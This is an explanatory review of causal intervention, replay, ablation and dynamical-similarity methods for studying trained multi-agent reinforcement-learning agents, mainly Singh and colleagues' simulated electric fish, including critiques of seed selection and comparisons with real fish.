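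Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, prove a formula that always adds up. The total effect equals the effect through the agents' later actions, minus the effect of undoing the original change while those later actions stay as they were in the altered run. In the example, this is −1 − (9 − 4) = −6. (Their version fixes the later actions of every agent, including the altered one, whereas A continues to choose its own actions here.)

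They applied the formula to a simulated hospital where an AI recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one case where treatment failed, a different action at one step would have given an 82% chance of success. About 46% of that effect came from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest from the change in the patient's condition. Across 8,728 alternative actions, the separate effects through the clinician and the AI did not add up to their joint effect, with discrepancies of up to 95%.

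In groups of three or more, it is also harder to measure how much of an effect passes through one fish. An experimenter might let fish B respond while replaying the actions of fish C and D. But B normally responds to C and D as well, and they can no longer react to what B does. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, solve this by first working out what B would do if all the fish could respond. They then combine those actions with the other fish's actions from the normal run.

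Researchers choose between live and replayed partners according to their question. *MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining collective behaviour, overrides one agent's actions and lets the others respond, so it measures the total effect. *Bias Cascade* (2026), which concerns simulated societies of language models, warns that holding variables fixed after an intervention can block the effect being studied. In driving research, *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues for replay because, with reactive traffic, a test of one car would also depend on how well the simulator models the other drivers. For foragers, replay is more useful for studying one agent's network, but live partners are needed to predict what will happen in the group.

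### When replay becomes unrealistic

Replayed partners become less realistic as the altered agent departs from its original path. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduces the nuPlan driving benchmark, notes that a simulation with replayed traffic quickly diverges once the tested car acts differently from the recording. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) put one car on a new path in 2,636 driving scenarios and replayed the rest of the traffic for the next eight seconds. That car was in at least one collision in 83% of the scenarios. The researchers had selected scenarios in which other drivers would need to react, so the rate would be lower in ordinary traffic.

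A replayed forager can fail in similar ways. It may flee from an attacker that is no longer behind it or swim to a pellet that the altered agent has already eaten. If the two agents meet, a simulator that prevents overlap has to push the altered agent aside or take the replayed one off its recorded path. The altered agent then receives inputs that no live partner would produce, and those inputs alone may change its behaviour.

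Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring only the first second or so after an intervention. They can also count events such as collisions and visits to missing food, and discard the replay once these become common. These precautions work for measuring immediate changes in turning or pulsing, but they are less useful for measuring food eaten over a whole episode, because small differences in position have time to grow.

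### Silencing one fish

Singh and colleagues silenced a single fish's pulses for the whole test and left its policy otherwise intact. The tank measured 70 by 70 cm and contained patchy food. The group with the muted fish ate less in total than an intact group, and its members stayed further from their nearest neighbours.

The paper's results section describes silencing "one of two agents", but its methods section describes silencing one of four. The difference matters because an agent whose only partner is silenced receives no pulses from neighbours, whereas in a group of four each remaining agent still has two pulsing neighbours.

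Singh and colleagues conclude that active electrocommunication supports both foraging and spacing. They define communication as pulses that other fish sense through their Knollenorgans and that influence those fish. However, muting a fish also removes electric images of nearby objects for both that fish and its neighbours. The table compares muting fish A with three narrower changes that a simulator could make.

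| Change | Others detect A's pulses | Others get images from A's pulses | A gets images from its own pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute A | No | No | No |
| Hide A from the others' Knollenorgans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove the images A's pulses give others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Remove the images A's pulses give A | Yes | Yes | No |

The paper's other experiments suggest that the loss of food came more from losing images than from losing communication. Disabling the Knollenorgans hardly changed how much groups ate in a tank of the same size. In a smaller tank, fish ate far less without images from their neighbours' pulses, but about as much as usual without images from their own. The most likely explanation is therefore that the muted fish no longer helped its neighbours sense food. But fish in the larger tank are further apart on average, so images from their own pulses may matter more there.

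The result for spacing is harder to explain, because fish without Knollenorgans moved closer together, while muting one fish increased the distance between them. If the pulses only kept other fish away, both interventions should have brought the fish closer. Perhaps the others no longer gathered around the muted fish because they could not detect it from a distance, or perhaps it found less food and so spent less time at patches where others were feeding.

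Reporting the muted fish's food separately from its neighbours' would help. If only the muted fish ate less, the cause was probably the loss of its own images. If its neighbours ate less, the cause was probably the loss of its pulses.

Replay could separate the causes further. An experimenter could mute A while the other fish repeat their recorded movements and pulses. Any initial change in A's behaviour would have to come from losing its own images, since its neighbours would still be pulsing as before. In a second test, A could repeat its recorded path without pulsing while the others respond freely. This would show how the others react to A's silence when its movements stay the same.

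Muting also creates an unfamiliar situation. In its neighbours' Knollenorgan input, the muted fish's slots look the same as those of an absent fish, yet the neighbours can still detect its body at close range. During training, a fish could have met a neighbour that was briefly silent, but probably not one that never pulsed. Some of the change in behaviour may be a reaction to this unfamiliarity, and replay would not rule this out.

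### A resident and an intruder

Singh and colleagues also tested whether one fish helps another to find food. They placed a resident on a single patch in the middle of a 150 by 150 cm tank, and an intruder at a random position within 100 cm of the resident. Unlike the food in the other foraging tests, this patch kept refilling. They ran 100 trials each with an intruder larger than, the same size as, and smaller than the resident.

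The intruder ate more when the resident was there than when it was alone. The resident ate about as much with an intruder as without one, which is less surprising when the food keeps refilling. Intruders larger than the resident gained food faster than smaller ones. In the paper's example paths, a large intruder swims straight to the patch and displaces the resident, one of equal size shares the patch, and a small one approaches indirectly.

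A resident could help an intruder in several ways. An intruder senses food directly only within about 5 cm, so the resident's pulses could act as a beacon. The pulses could also produce images of the food around the resident. Or the resident could respond to the approaching intruder in a way that guides the intruder to the patch.

To test whether the last of these is necessary, the researchers replaced the resident with a programmed random walker that stayed within the patch and ignored both the intruder and all sensory input. They varied its size, starting position and pulse rate, and whether it moved, across 300 conditions.

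Intruders reached the patch more often when the walker stayed still than when it moved. They also generally reached it more often when the walker pulsed than when it was silent, and most often at intermediate pulse rates. Pulses therefore help an intruder even when the walker cannot respond to it, which rules out explanations that require the resident to adjust its movements or signals to the intruder. The walker's pulses followed a simple random schedule, so the intruder doesn't need the particular timing that a trained fish produces.

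A live resident's responses could still add to the benefit. To measure how much they add, researchers would have to compare a live resident with a walker that has the same size, movement and pulse rate. They should record how much the intruder eats as well as whether it reaches the patch, because a live resident might bite an intruder that has already arrived.

The walker never leaves the patch, so the test cannot show whether the intruder is looking for food or approaching a pulsing fish. Researchers could put the walker in an empty part of the tank and see whether the intruder goes there instead. Disabling only the intruder's Knollenorgans would show whether the intruder follows the direction of the pulses or uses the images they produce.

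Biologists use similar partners with live fish. Worm, Kirschbaum and von der Emde (2017), in *Social interactions between live and artificial weakly electric fish*, studied how individual mormyrids followed and signalled to a moving dummy that played different sequences of electric pulses. *Electric signal synchronization as a behavioural strategy to generate social attention*, a later paper, reviews experiments in which a robot drew fish out of a shelter. The fish came out only if the robot emitted pulses, but they did not need to see it. Even a moving source of pulses with no body produced the full range of social interactions. A live fish can thus treat a signal source as a partner, so its social behaviour towards a dummy does not show that the dummy is responding to it.

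### One altered copy or all of them

A change to the shared weights affects every fish, but a change to a hidden state, a sensor or an action can be limited to one. Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about what a unit does depending on whether they alter one fish or all of them.

Suppose four foragers compete for 40 pellets, and the episode lasts until all the food is gone. Each normally eats 10. Clamping a hidden unit in one forager slows that forager, so it eats 4 and the others eat 12 each. Clamping the same unit in all four slows them equally, so each eats 10 again.

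| Foragers clamped | Food per clamped forager | Food per other forager | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | 40 |
| One | 4 | 12 | 40 |
| All four | 10 | – | 40 |

A researcher who clamps every copy of the unit would conclude that it has no effect on food intake, while one who clamps a single copy would find a large effect. Both measurements are correct, because the unit affects a forager's ability to compete but not how much the group eats. The reverse can happen if each forager's pulses help the others find food. Silencing one forager may then have little effect because the others still pulse, while silencing all four could greatly reduce the group's total intake.

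Several foragers in one episode also don't provide independent samples. They share the same tank and food, and each responds to the others. *Bias Cascade* treats the whole group or sequence of interactions as one experimental unit for this reason. If *m* foragers take part in each of *n* episodes, and the correlation between foragers in the same episode is ρ, the effective number of samples for estimating their average is

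n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

Thirty episodes with four fish give 120 individual records. If ρ, the correlation between fish in the same episode, is 0.5 because some layouts are easier for everyone, these records estimate the average as precisely as 48 independent records would. If ρ is 1, the equivalent is 30. Competition can make ρ negative, since a pellet eaten by one fish is lost to the others. The average is then more precise than the number of records suggests, but differences between fish are less precise. Singh and colleagues use different units for different analyses, including whole episodes, individual fish within episodes, pairs and single interactions. It is safer to calculate one result per episode, or to resample whole episodes when estimating uncertainty.

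### Signalling without a listener

The pulses of the trained fish contain information about what they are doing. Their pulse rate builds up before they bite and rises sharply around the time they eat. But a signal can contain information without influencing other agents. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on its observations or actions, from positive listening, where a message changes another agent's behaviour.

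Pairs of agents trained on simple games in which their combined actions determined the rewards. The possible rewards changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents exchanged messages without any penalty to their rewards. In the largest games, each agent had eight actions and ten possible messages.

Agents came to send messages that predicted their own next actions. The researchers measured this with speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action, which is zero when the two are unrelated. In another version, they replaced every message with a random one before the other agent received it, so the messages could not help either agent. The messages agents sent still predicted their next actions just as well.

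| Training in the eight-action game | Speaker consistency |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.54 |
| Messages replaced before arrival | 0.60 |
| No training of the message output | 0.69 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.02 |

As the last two rows show, messages were related to actions because an agent's network normally computed both from the same hidden layer. Training organised this layer around the action the agent was about to take, so even an untrained message output produced different messages for different actions. When a separate network computed the messages, the relationship almost disappeared.

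The receivers largely ignored the messages. When Lowe and colleagues changed a message and recalculated the receiver's action probabilities, the probabilities barely changed in 99.9% of the eight-action games. An agent could already predict its partner's action from the visible rewards, so the message added little.

The electric fish's pulses could be misinterpreted in the same way, because the network computes pulses, movements and bites from one hidden state. Even if no other fish responds to the pulses, a fish's pulse rate could rise around eating as a by-product of that shared state, or because pulsing helps it sense more food. Lowe and colleagues' agents did not have this second reason to signal.

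The experiment with the random walker is better evidence of listening, because the researchers set the pulse rate and measured the effect on another fish. It shows that pulses from a patch can influence an intruder, either as signals or through the images they produce. It doesn't show that fish respond to the extra pulses around eating. Researchers could test this by replaying a recorded resident with its pulses at their original times in one condition and at shuffled times in another, keeping the total number of pulses the same.

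To test listening more precisely, a researcher could copy a fish's hidden state at one moment, change only the Knollenorgan input, and compare the resulting actions. Suppose the fish turns towards a small neighbour with probability 0.7 if it detects a pulse and 0.3 if it doesn't. If pulses are present half the time, they provide 0.12 bits of information about the turn. Suppose also that the probabilities are reversed for large neighbours. The influence is still 0.12 bits for each size. But if the researcher pools equal numbers of small and large neighbours, the fish turns towards its neighbour half the time with or without a pulse, so the measured influence is zero. Lowe and colleagues therefore measure influence separately in each situation before averaging.

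*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) uses a pooled measure to study agents without a message channel. Three pursuers chased a faster target, and each could observe the others' positions. The mutual information between one pursuer's action and another's next action reached 0.375 bits per step in the best-coordinated pursuers, compared with at most 0.15 in the baselines. This could reflect signalling through position, but some of the shared information may come from the pursuers reacting to the same target. Position is also harder to remove than a message, since even a muted fish reveals its location to neighbours within a few centimetres.

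Lowe and colleagues also warn against removing a communication channel from trained agents to test whether the messages are useful. As in sensor ablations, the agents then receive unfamiliar input, which can make the result misleading. Lowe and colleagues recommend changing individual messages to measure listening, and training agents from scratch with and without the channel to measure its benefit.

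### Applying interpretability methods to groups

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should make much more use of methods that explain a trained network directly, such as probes, steering and tracing the internal pathways behind a decision. They argue that the main alternative, designing a network to be understandable from the start, restricts what the network can learn and becomes harder to use as tasks and groups grow. Direct methods also work on agents that are already trained.

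Grupen's thesis describes an alternative, a policy that first estimates named concepts, such as a teammate's orientation, and then chooses its action from those estimates. An experimenter can overwrite one of these estimates and see whether the team does worse. In a cooperative task, these interventions distinguished agents that relied on their teammates from agents that acted independently. The concepts have clear labels, unlike the units of a GRU, but the researcher has to choose them before training. The finding also applies only to policies with this design, so it cannot explain an ordinary recurrent policy that is already trained.

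Poupart and colleagues suggest using direct methods to identify agents with similar roles, decode learned messages and measure each agent's contribution to a team. They also propose steering agents to improve coordination, for example by making them take turns at different resource sites, which would be a natural experiment for foragers. They call these proposals speculative and do not test them in the paper.

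They also acknowledge that interpretability methods can produce illusions, that there is usually no known correct explanation to check against, and that causal effects are hard to separate. The last problem is especially serious in a group. They suggest that researchers can study each agent independently with single-agent methods. This is reasonable for finding out what a hidden state contains, but it leaves out how partners respond when an agent is steered.

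Suppose researchers steer one forager towards a distant patch and the group eats more. The steered forager may have found extra food, or its departure may have left more for the others. Its departure could also have led another forager to change patches. Recording each forager's intake would help to separate the first two explanations, and replaying the others' recorded movements, so that they cannot react, would test the third. If the steering vector changes the forager's destination only when the others can react, it may be acting through their responses and not through the forager's own representation of the patch.

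## Do the findings hold across training runs, networks and animals?

Singh and colleagues ran their sensor ablations, muting tests and intruder tests on a single trained policy. A second training run with the same code and rewards could produce simulated fish that eat just as much but compute their actions differently, and real fish could compute theirs in yet another way.

### Equal reward, different computation

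The made-up forager from the first section circles for twelve steps after one sighting of food, until its fading memory h drops below 0.3. Another forager could use a countdown c instead. Each sighting sets c to 12, c falls by 1 per step, and the forager circles while c is above 0.

If sightings are always far apart during training, the two foragers move identically and earn the same reward. They behave differently only in situations that training didn't include. For example, after sightings on two successive steps, the forager with h circles for eighteen steps and the one with the countdown circles for twelve.

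Training runs can also diverge because the fish learn in groups. In one run, the fish might learn to avoid a neighbour's pulses, and in another to approach them because they often come from a food patch. Either habit could work when all the fish in the tank have the same weights. Putting fish from different runs in one tank would show whether they depend on such shared habits.

Researchers have found this kind of variety in many recurrent networks. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained with identical settings found qualitatively different solutions to several tasks. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task also developed different internal structures, although one group of units stayed largely independent of the rest in most runs. A feature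 that recurs across runs is a better candidate for a general explanation than one found in a single network.

### What makes networks more alike

The largest study of the question is *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024). Satpreet Singh and Kanaka Rajan worked on both this study and the electric-fish paper. Solution degeneracy means that networks with similar performance differ in how they achieve it. The team trained 3,400 simple recurrent networks, with 50 starting points for each condition, and stopped training each network soon after its error fell to a fixed level. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave, and tracking position from speed and direction.

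They measured differences at three levels:

- **Behaviour.** They doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how widely the networks' errors varied.
- **Dynamics.** They used Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which fits a matrix A to each network that predicts its next state from its recent ones. It then rotates or reflects one network's matrix to match the other's as closely as possible, and the remaining difference is the distance: d = min ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖, where C is the rotation or reflection.
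- **Weights.** They compared the recurrent weights after renumbering one network's units to give the best match, since the order of the units is arbitrary.

Two samples of activity from the same network also differ slightly under DSA. These distances were on average about a tenth of those between networks, so sampling variation alone doesn't explain the differences between networks.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
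|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for complex weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity rather than using whatever its random starting weights produce. Harder tasks led to more feature learning, so the networks' weights moved further from their different starting points. This may be why the weights ended up further from each other even as the dynamics converged.

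Networks' dynamics became more alike when a task was made harder by adding a second objective, which was to report the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign. The extra position objective in ForageWorld might have a similar effect. If so, agreement between those agents would partly reflect the objective the researchers added, and agents trained by reward alone could still differ.

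The electric fish have a large network and a fairly hard task, which should favour similar dynamics. But Huang and colleagues trained their networks on correct answers, not by reward, and tested GRUs on only one task and one of the four factors. They also held the strength of feature learning constant when they varied network size. In ordinary training, a larger network may learn fewer new features, which can make the dynamics less alike. A forager's actions also determine what it senses next, so small early differences between two runs can lead the networks to learn from different experience.

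Networks with strong feature learning had similar dynamics on the task they were trained for but varied more on longer trials. Disabling a sense also puts a policy in a situation it did not meet in training, so two policies that forage equally well could respond differently to losing it. Sensor ablation results therefore especially need to be repeated in other training runs.

### How the fish policy was chosen

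To choose among their 20 seeds, Singh and colleagues tested each policy on episodes that were not part of training. For each seed, they fitted a straight line to the food each fish ate:

food eaten = β₀ + β₁ · size

They first excluded seeds whose median β₀ was zero or negative, to avoid policies in which some fish failed to forage. They then ranked the remaining seeds by the total food eaten, the median slope β₁, and the median R² of the fit, which measures how consistently size predicts food. They used the top-ranked seed, S1, for the detailed analyses.

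A high slope means that larger fish eat more, so the selection favoured the pattern that the paper later shows for S1. If the slopes of 20 policies varied randomly around zero, the highest would be about 1.9 standard deviations above zero on average. A researcher who reported only that policy would find a clear advantage for large fish, even though training does not generally produce one. The actual selection was milder because slope was only one of three criteria. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe the relation between size and food as "a quantitative confirmation, not an independent finding".

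The same caution applies to two results that probably correlate with the slope: large fish bite more, and large intruders gain food faster than small ones. Neither was a selection criterion, but if large fish eat much more under a policy, they probably also win more contests. The paper calls S1 representative, but S1 was the best of 20 by the selection criteria, so it is unlikely to be typical.

Choosing S1 was reasonable because real electric fish show size-based dominance, and a policy in which one fish starves would be a poor model of a group. The selection is a problem only if the selected property is treated as a discovery, or if readers assume that other results from S1 hold for most seeds.

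### What the other seeds confirm

| Result | Seeds reported |
|---|---|
| Reward during training, food eaten, slope of food against size | All 20 |
| Pulse intervals, food against size, sizes of biters and bitten fish, spread of hidden-state variance | Top three |
| Sensor ablations, muting, intruder tests, decoding while foraging, effect of group size on dimensionality, PLSC | S1 only |

Training succeeded in all 20 runs, with total rewards per episode ending between about 100 and 160. The performance of these policies therefore varies more than that of the networks Huang and colleagues compared, and some of the other differences between the policies may come from how well they forage.

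Singh and colleagues report that the top three seeds share size-based dominance, structured pulsing and low-dimensional hidden activity. Size-based dominance was a criterion for being in the top three. For pulsing, they show the distribution of intervals, but not whether the other two policies also pulse faster around eating and biting. For hidden activity, they show how the variance is spread over directions, but not what those directions encode.

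Even three random seeds would be too few to show that a result is typical. If a share q of all training runs produced an effect, the chance of seeing it in all three runs would be q³. That chance is still 5% when q is 0.37, so all three runs could show an effect that most training runs lack. Seeing the effect in twenty runs out of twenty would rule out any share below about 0.86 at the same 5% level.

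Testing the rest would take little extra work because the policies already exist. Researchers could repeat the ablations, probes and PLSC on each and report how many seeds show each effect. These analyses don't require matching individual units between networks. Unit ablation and clamping are harder to repeat because unit 30 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 30 in another. Researchers would have to choose units by what they do, as Jiang and colleagues did across ten pairs of agents. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that the strength of their clamping effect varies between runs.

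### Opposite effects in two versions of the paper

In the first version of *Understanding Electro-communication and Electro-sensing in Weakly Electric Fish* (2025), Singh and colleagues reported how two kinds of sensing affect pulse rates. The removals in the revised version seem to show the opposite effects.

| Source of information | First version: effect of having it | Revision: effect of removing it |
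|---|---|---|
| Long-range detection of pulses | More pulsing under competition | More pulsing |
| Images from other fish's pulses | Less pulsing | Less pulsing |

The two versions' results contradict each other only if both tested comparable policies in comparable ways. If having a sense makes fish pulse more, we would expect them to pulse less without it, but the revision disables senses in an already trained policy, tests only S1, and uses a different tank size and food layout for each of the two removals.

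One possible explanation is that the policies themselves differ. Pulse rate was not a criterion for choosing S1, so the selection did not favour a policy that resembles an earlier one in this respect. If the sign of the effect varies between training runs, two policies can easily show opposite effects.

A sense can also affect behavior differently during training than during a test. For example, if fish learn in training that their pulses help competitors find food, they may pulse less than fish trained without images from each other's pulses. Disabling those images in the trained policy would not undo this restraint, but the fish would detect less food. Because the revised policy pulses most around the time it eats, their pulse rate could then fall further. The sense would therefore lower pulsing through learning but raise it from moment to moment.

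The result for long-range sensing could depend on competition. A fish might pulse more when it detects rivals and food is scarce. The revised ablation used an intermediate food level, and fish without long-range sensing moved closer together and bit more. Fish controlled by the policy also pulse more around bites, so the extra contact may have raised the pulse rate by more than the loss of distant signals lowered it.

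To find the cause, researchers would have to run both versions' policies through the same tests and train new policies without each sense. The code and some trained policies are public, so other researchers could do much of this work. The revised study tested several sensor combinations with half and a quarter of the usual patchy food, but its text does not discuss how pulse rates changed in those tests. It is not yet settled whether either sense raises or lowers pulse rates.

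### Comparing dynamics when inputs differ

Hidden states are hard to compare across fish policies because each policy leads its fish into different situations. This can make one network look like two different networks in DSA, as the forager with the memory h shows. In an empty arena, h shrinks to 0.9 of its value at each step, so a fit that ignores input gives A = 0.9. If food is always in range, h rises to 10 and stays there, and the same fit gives A = 1.

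Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, deal with this by including the input in the model:

x(t+1) = A · x(t) + B · u(t)

Here, x is the network's state and u is its input. A describes how the state would change without input, and B describes how the input affects the state. For the forager, the fit gives A = 0.9 and B = 1 in either arena, as long as food is in range only some of the time. If the input never changes, the fit cannot separate the effect of A from that of B.

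Real networks are nonlinear, so the method first expands the state into a larger set of numbers in which a linear model fits better, for example by adding past values. It then compares how two networks respond over time to a brief input. That response is B at first, then AB, then A²B, and so on. For the forager, the first three values are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The method finds the rotation or reflection that best matches the two networks' responses, and uses it to calculate one distance between the A matrices and another between the B matrices.

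Huang, Ostrow and colleagues applied this to recurrent agents trained by reward to find the source of a smell in turbulent wind. Of 15 agents from separate training runs, they compared the best five, which succeeded in 20% to 65% of episodes, with five that never succeeded. Input affected the hidden states of the successful agents in similar ways, which differed from how it affected those of the unsuccessful agents. The two groups did not differ significantly in their networks' own dynamics. Input also strongly affected more directions of the hidden state in the successful agents than in the unsuccessful ones.

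This suggests that good solutions to the task have something in common. The comparison was between extremes, so it doesn't show that equally successful agents work in the same way. An agent that never finds the source also smells different things from one that does. InputDSA is designed to account for such differences, but Huang, Ostrow and colleagues note that state and input can be hard to separate when the input depends on the state, as it does when an agent's movements determine what it senses. Feeding the same recorded observations to every network would remove that difficulty, but it would also show each agent situations that it might never enter.

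For the electric fish, the most interesting columns of B would be those for the Knollenorgan inputs. If these columns were similar across the 20 seeds, the policies would share a way of responding to neighbours. The input to the method would need to include everything the network receives. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026), which applies the method to other agents trained by reward, combines the current observation with the previous action and reward. The fish also receive their previous action, but not their reward.

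Researchers are still working out how best to measure similarity of dynamics. *Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) proposes an alternative based on conjugacy, which holds when one system's trajectories can be mapped onto the other's without losing their structure. A claim that two policies share a mechanism would be safer if it held under more than one measure.

### Comparing the agents with real fish

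Singh and colleagues compared the intervals between pulses in their simulated fish with those in published recordings of pairs of real mormyrids. Both distributions were heavy-tailed, meaning that very long intervals were much more common than they would be at a constant pulse rate. Over the same range, a power law could fit both, with the frequency of an interval of length T proportional to T^(−α), but the exponents α differed.

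With an exponent of α = 2, an interval ten times as long is 100 times rarer, and with α = 3 it is 1,000 times rarer. The simulation fixes the shortest interval at one step of 12 milliseconds, which Singh and colleagues chose partly because it is close to the shortest interval seen in the real species. Agreement on the shortest intervals would therefore be weak evidence about what the simulated fish learned.

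Heavy tails are also easy to produce. For example, a fish might pulse with a probability of 0.5 per step near food and 0.02 per step elsewhere, with 90% of the intervals between pulses occurring near food. The average interval would be 6.8 steps, and about 1.3% of intervals would be longer than 100 steps. If the fish pulsed at a constant rate with the same average interval, only about one interval in eight million would be that long. Its pulse rate depends only on whether it senses food, so it needs no memory or knowledge of its neighbours.

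A distribution of intervals also doesn't show their order. Weimar, Maxeiner and colleagues (2025) describe how the highly variable intervals between mormyrid pulses form sequences that can convey information about context and behaviour. A stricter comparison would test whether the simulated fish produce similar sequences in similar situations. They are already known to differ from real fish in conflicts, where real subordinates sometimes stop pulsing altogether while simulated ones only pulse less.

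The matches with real fish so far concern behaviour that biologists had already described, such as curved paths to a target and continued feeding after the loss of one sense. Researchers can adjust a model, even unintentionally, until it reproduces known results, so a correct prediction about an experiment nobody has done would be stronger evidence. Besides their prediction about blocking the Knollenorgans, Singh and colleagues predict that larger intruders will displace smaller residents more often as the size difference grows. They collected no new animal data, and the ablation predictions have not yet been tested in fish.

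A successful test would show that the model predicts what fish do when they lose a sense, but the fish could still use a different internal mechanism. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers trained networks one after another and penalised each for activity that could be predicted linearly from the earlier ones. The resulting networks still solved the tasks, but stored information in constantly changing patterns of activity instead of the stable states that standard training tends to produce. Some did better in difficult conditions outside their training. Even if all 20 fish policies shared a mechanism, the reason might be that PPO tends to find it, and evolution might have found another.

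Singh and colleagues claim only that the senses, rewards and interactions in their model are sufficient to generate the behaviour. Their result shows that fish would not need a separate drive to communicate in order to change their pulsing around other fish, but it does not show that real fish learn their pulsing from similar rewards.

Recordings from animals could narrow the options further. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues suggest applying the same disturbance to a model and a living neural circuit, then comparing both their internal dynamics and their responses. The comparison has to work with a small sample of neurons. In one of their simulated examples, only 2 of a system's 20 dimensions were visible. Their method scored 0.83 out of 1 at grouping systems with the same true response to input, compared with 0.19 for a standard way of fitting A and B. Recording from a single fish as it senses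 artificial pulses would be a practical place to start.
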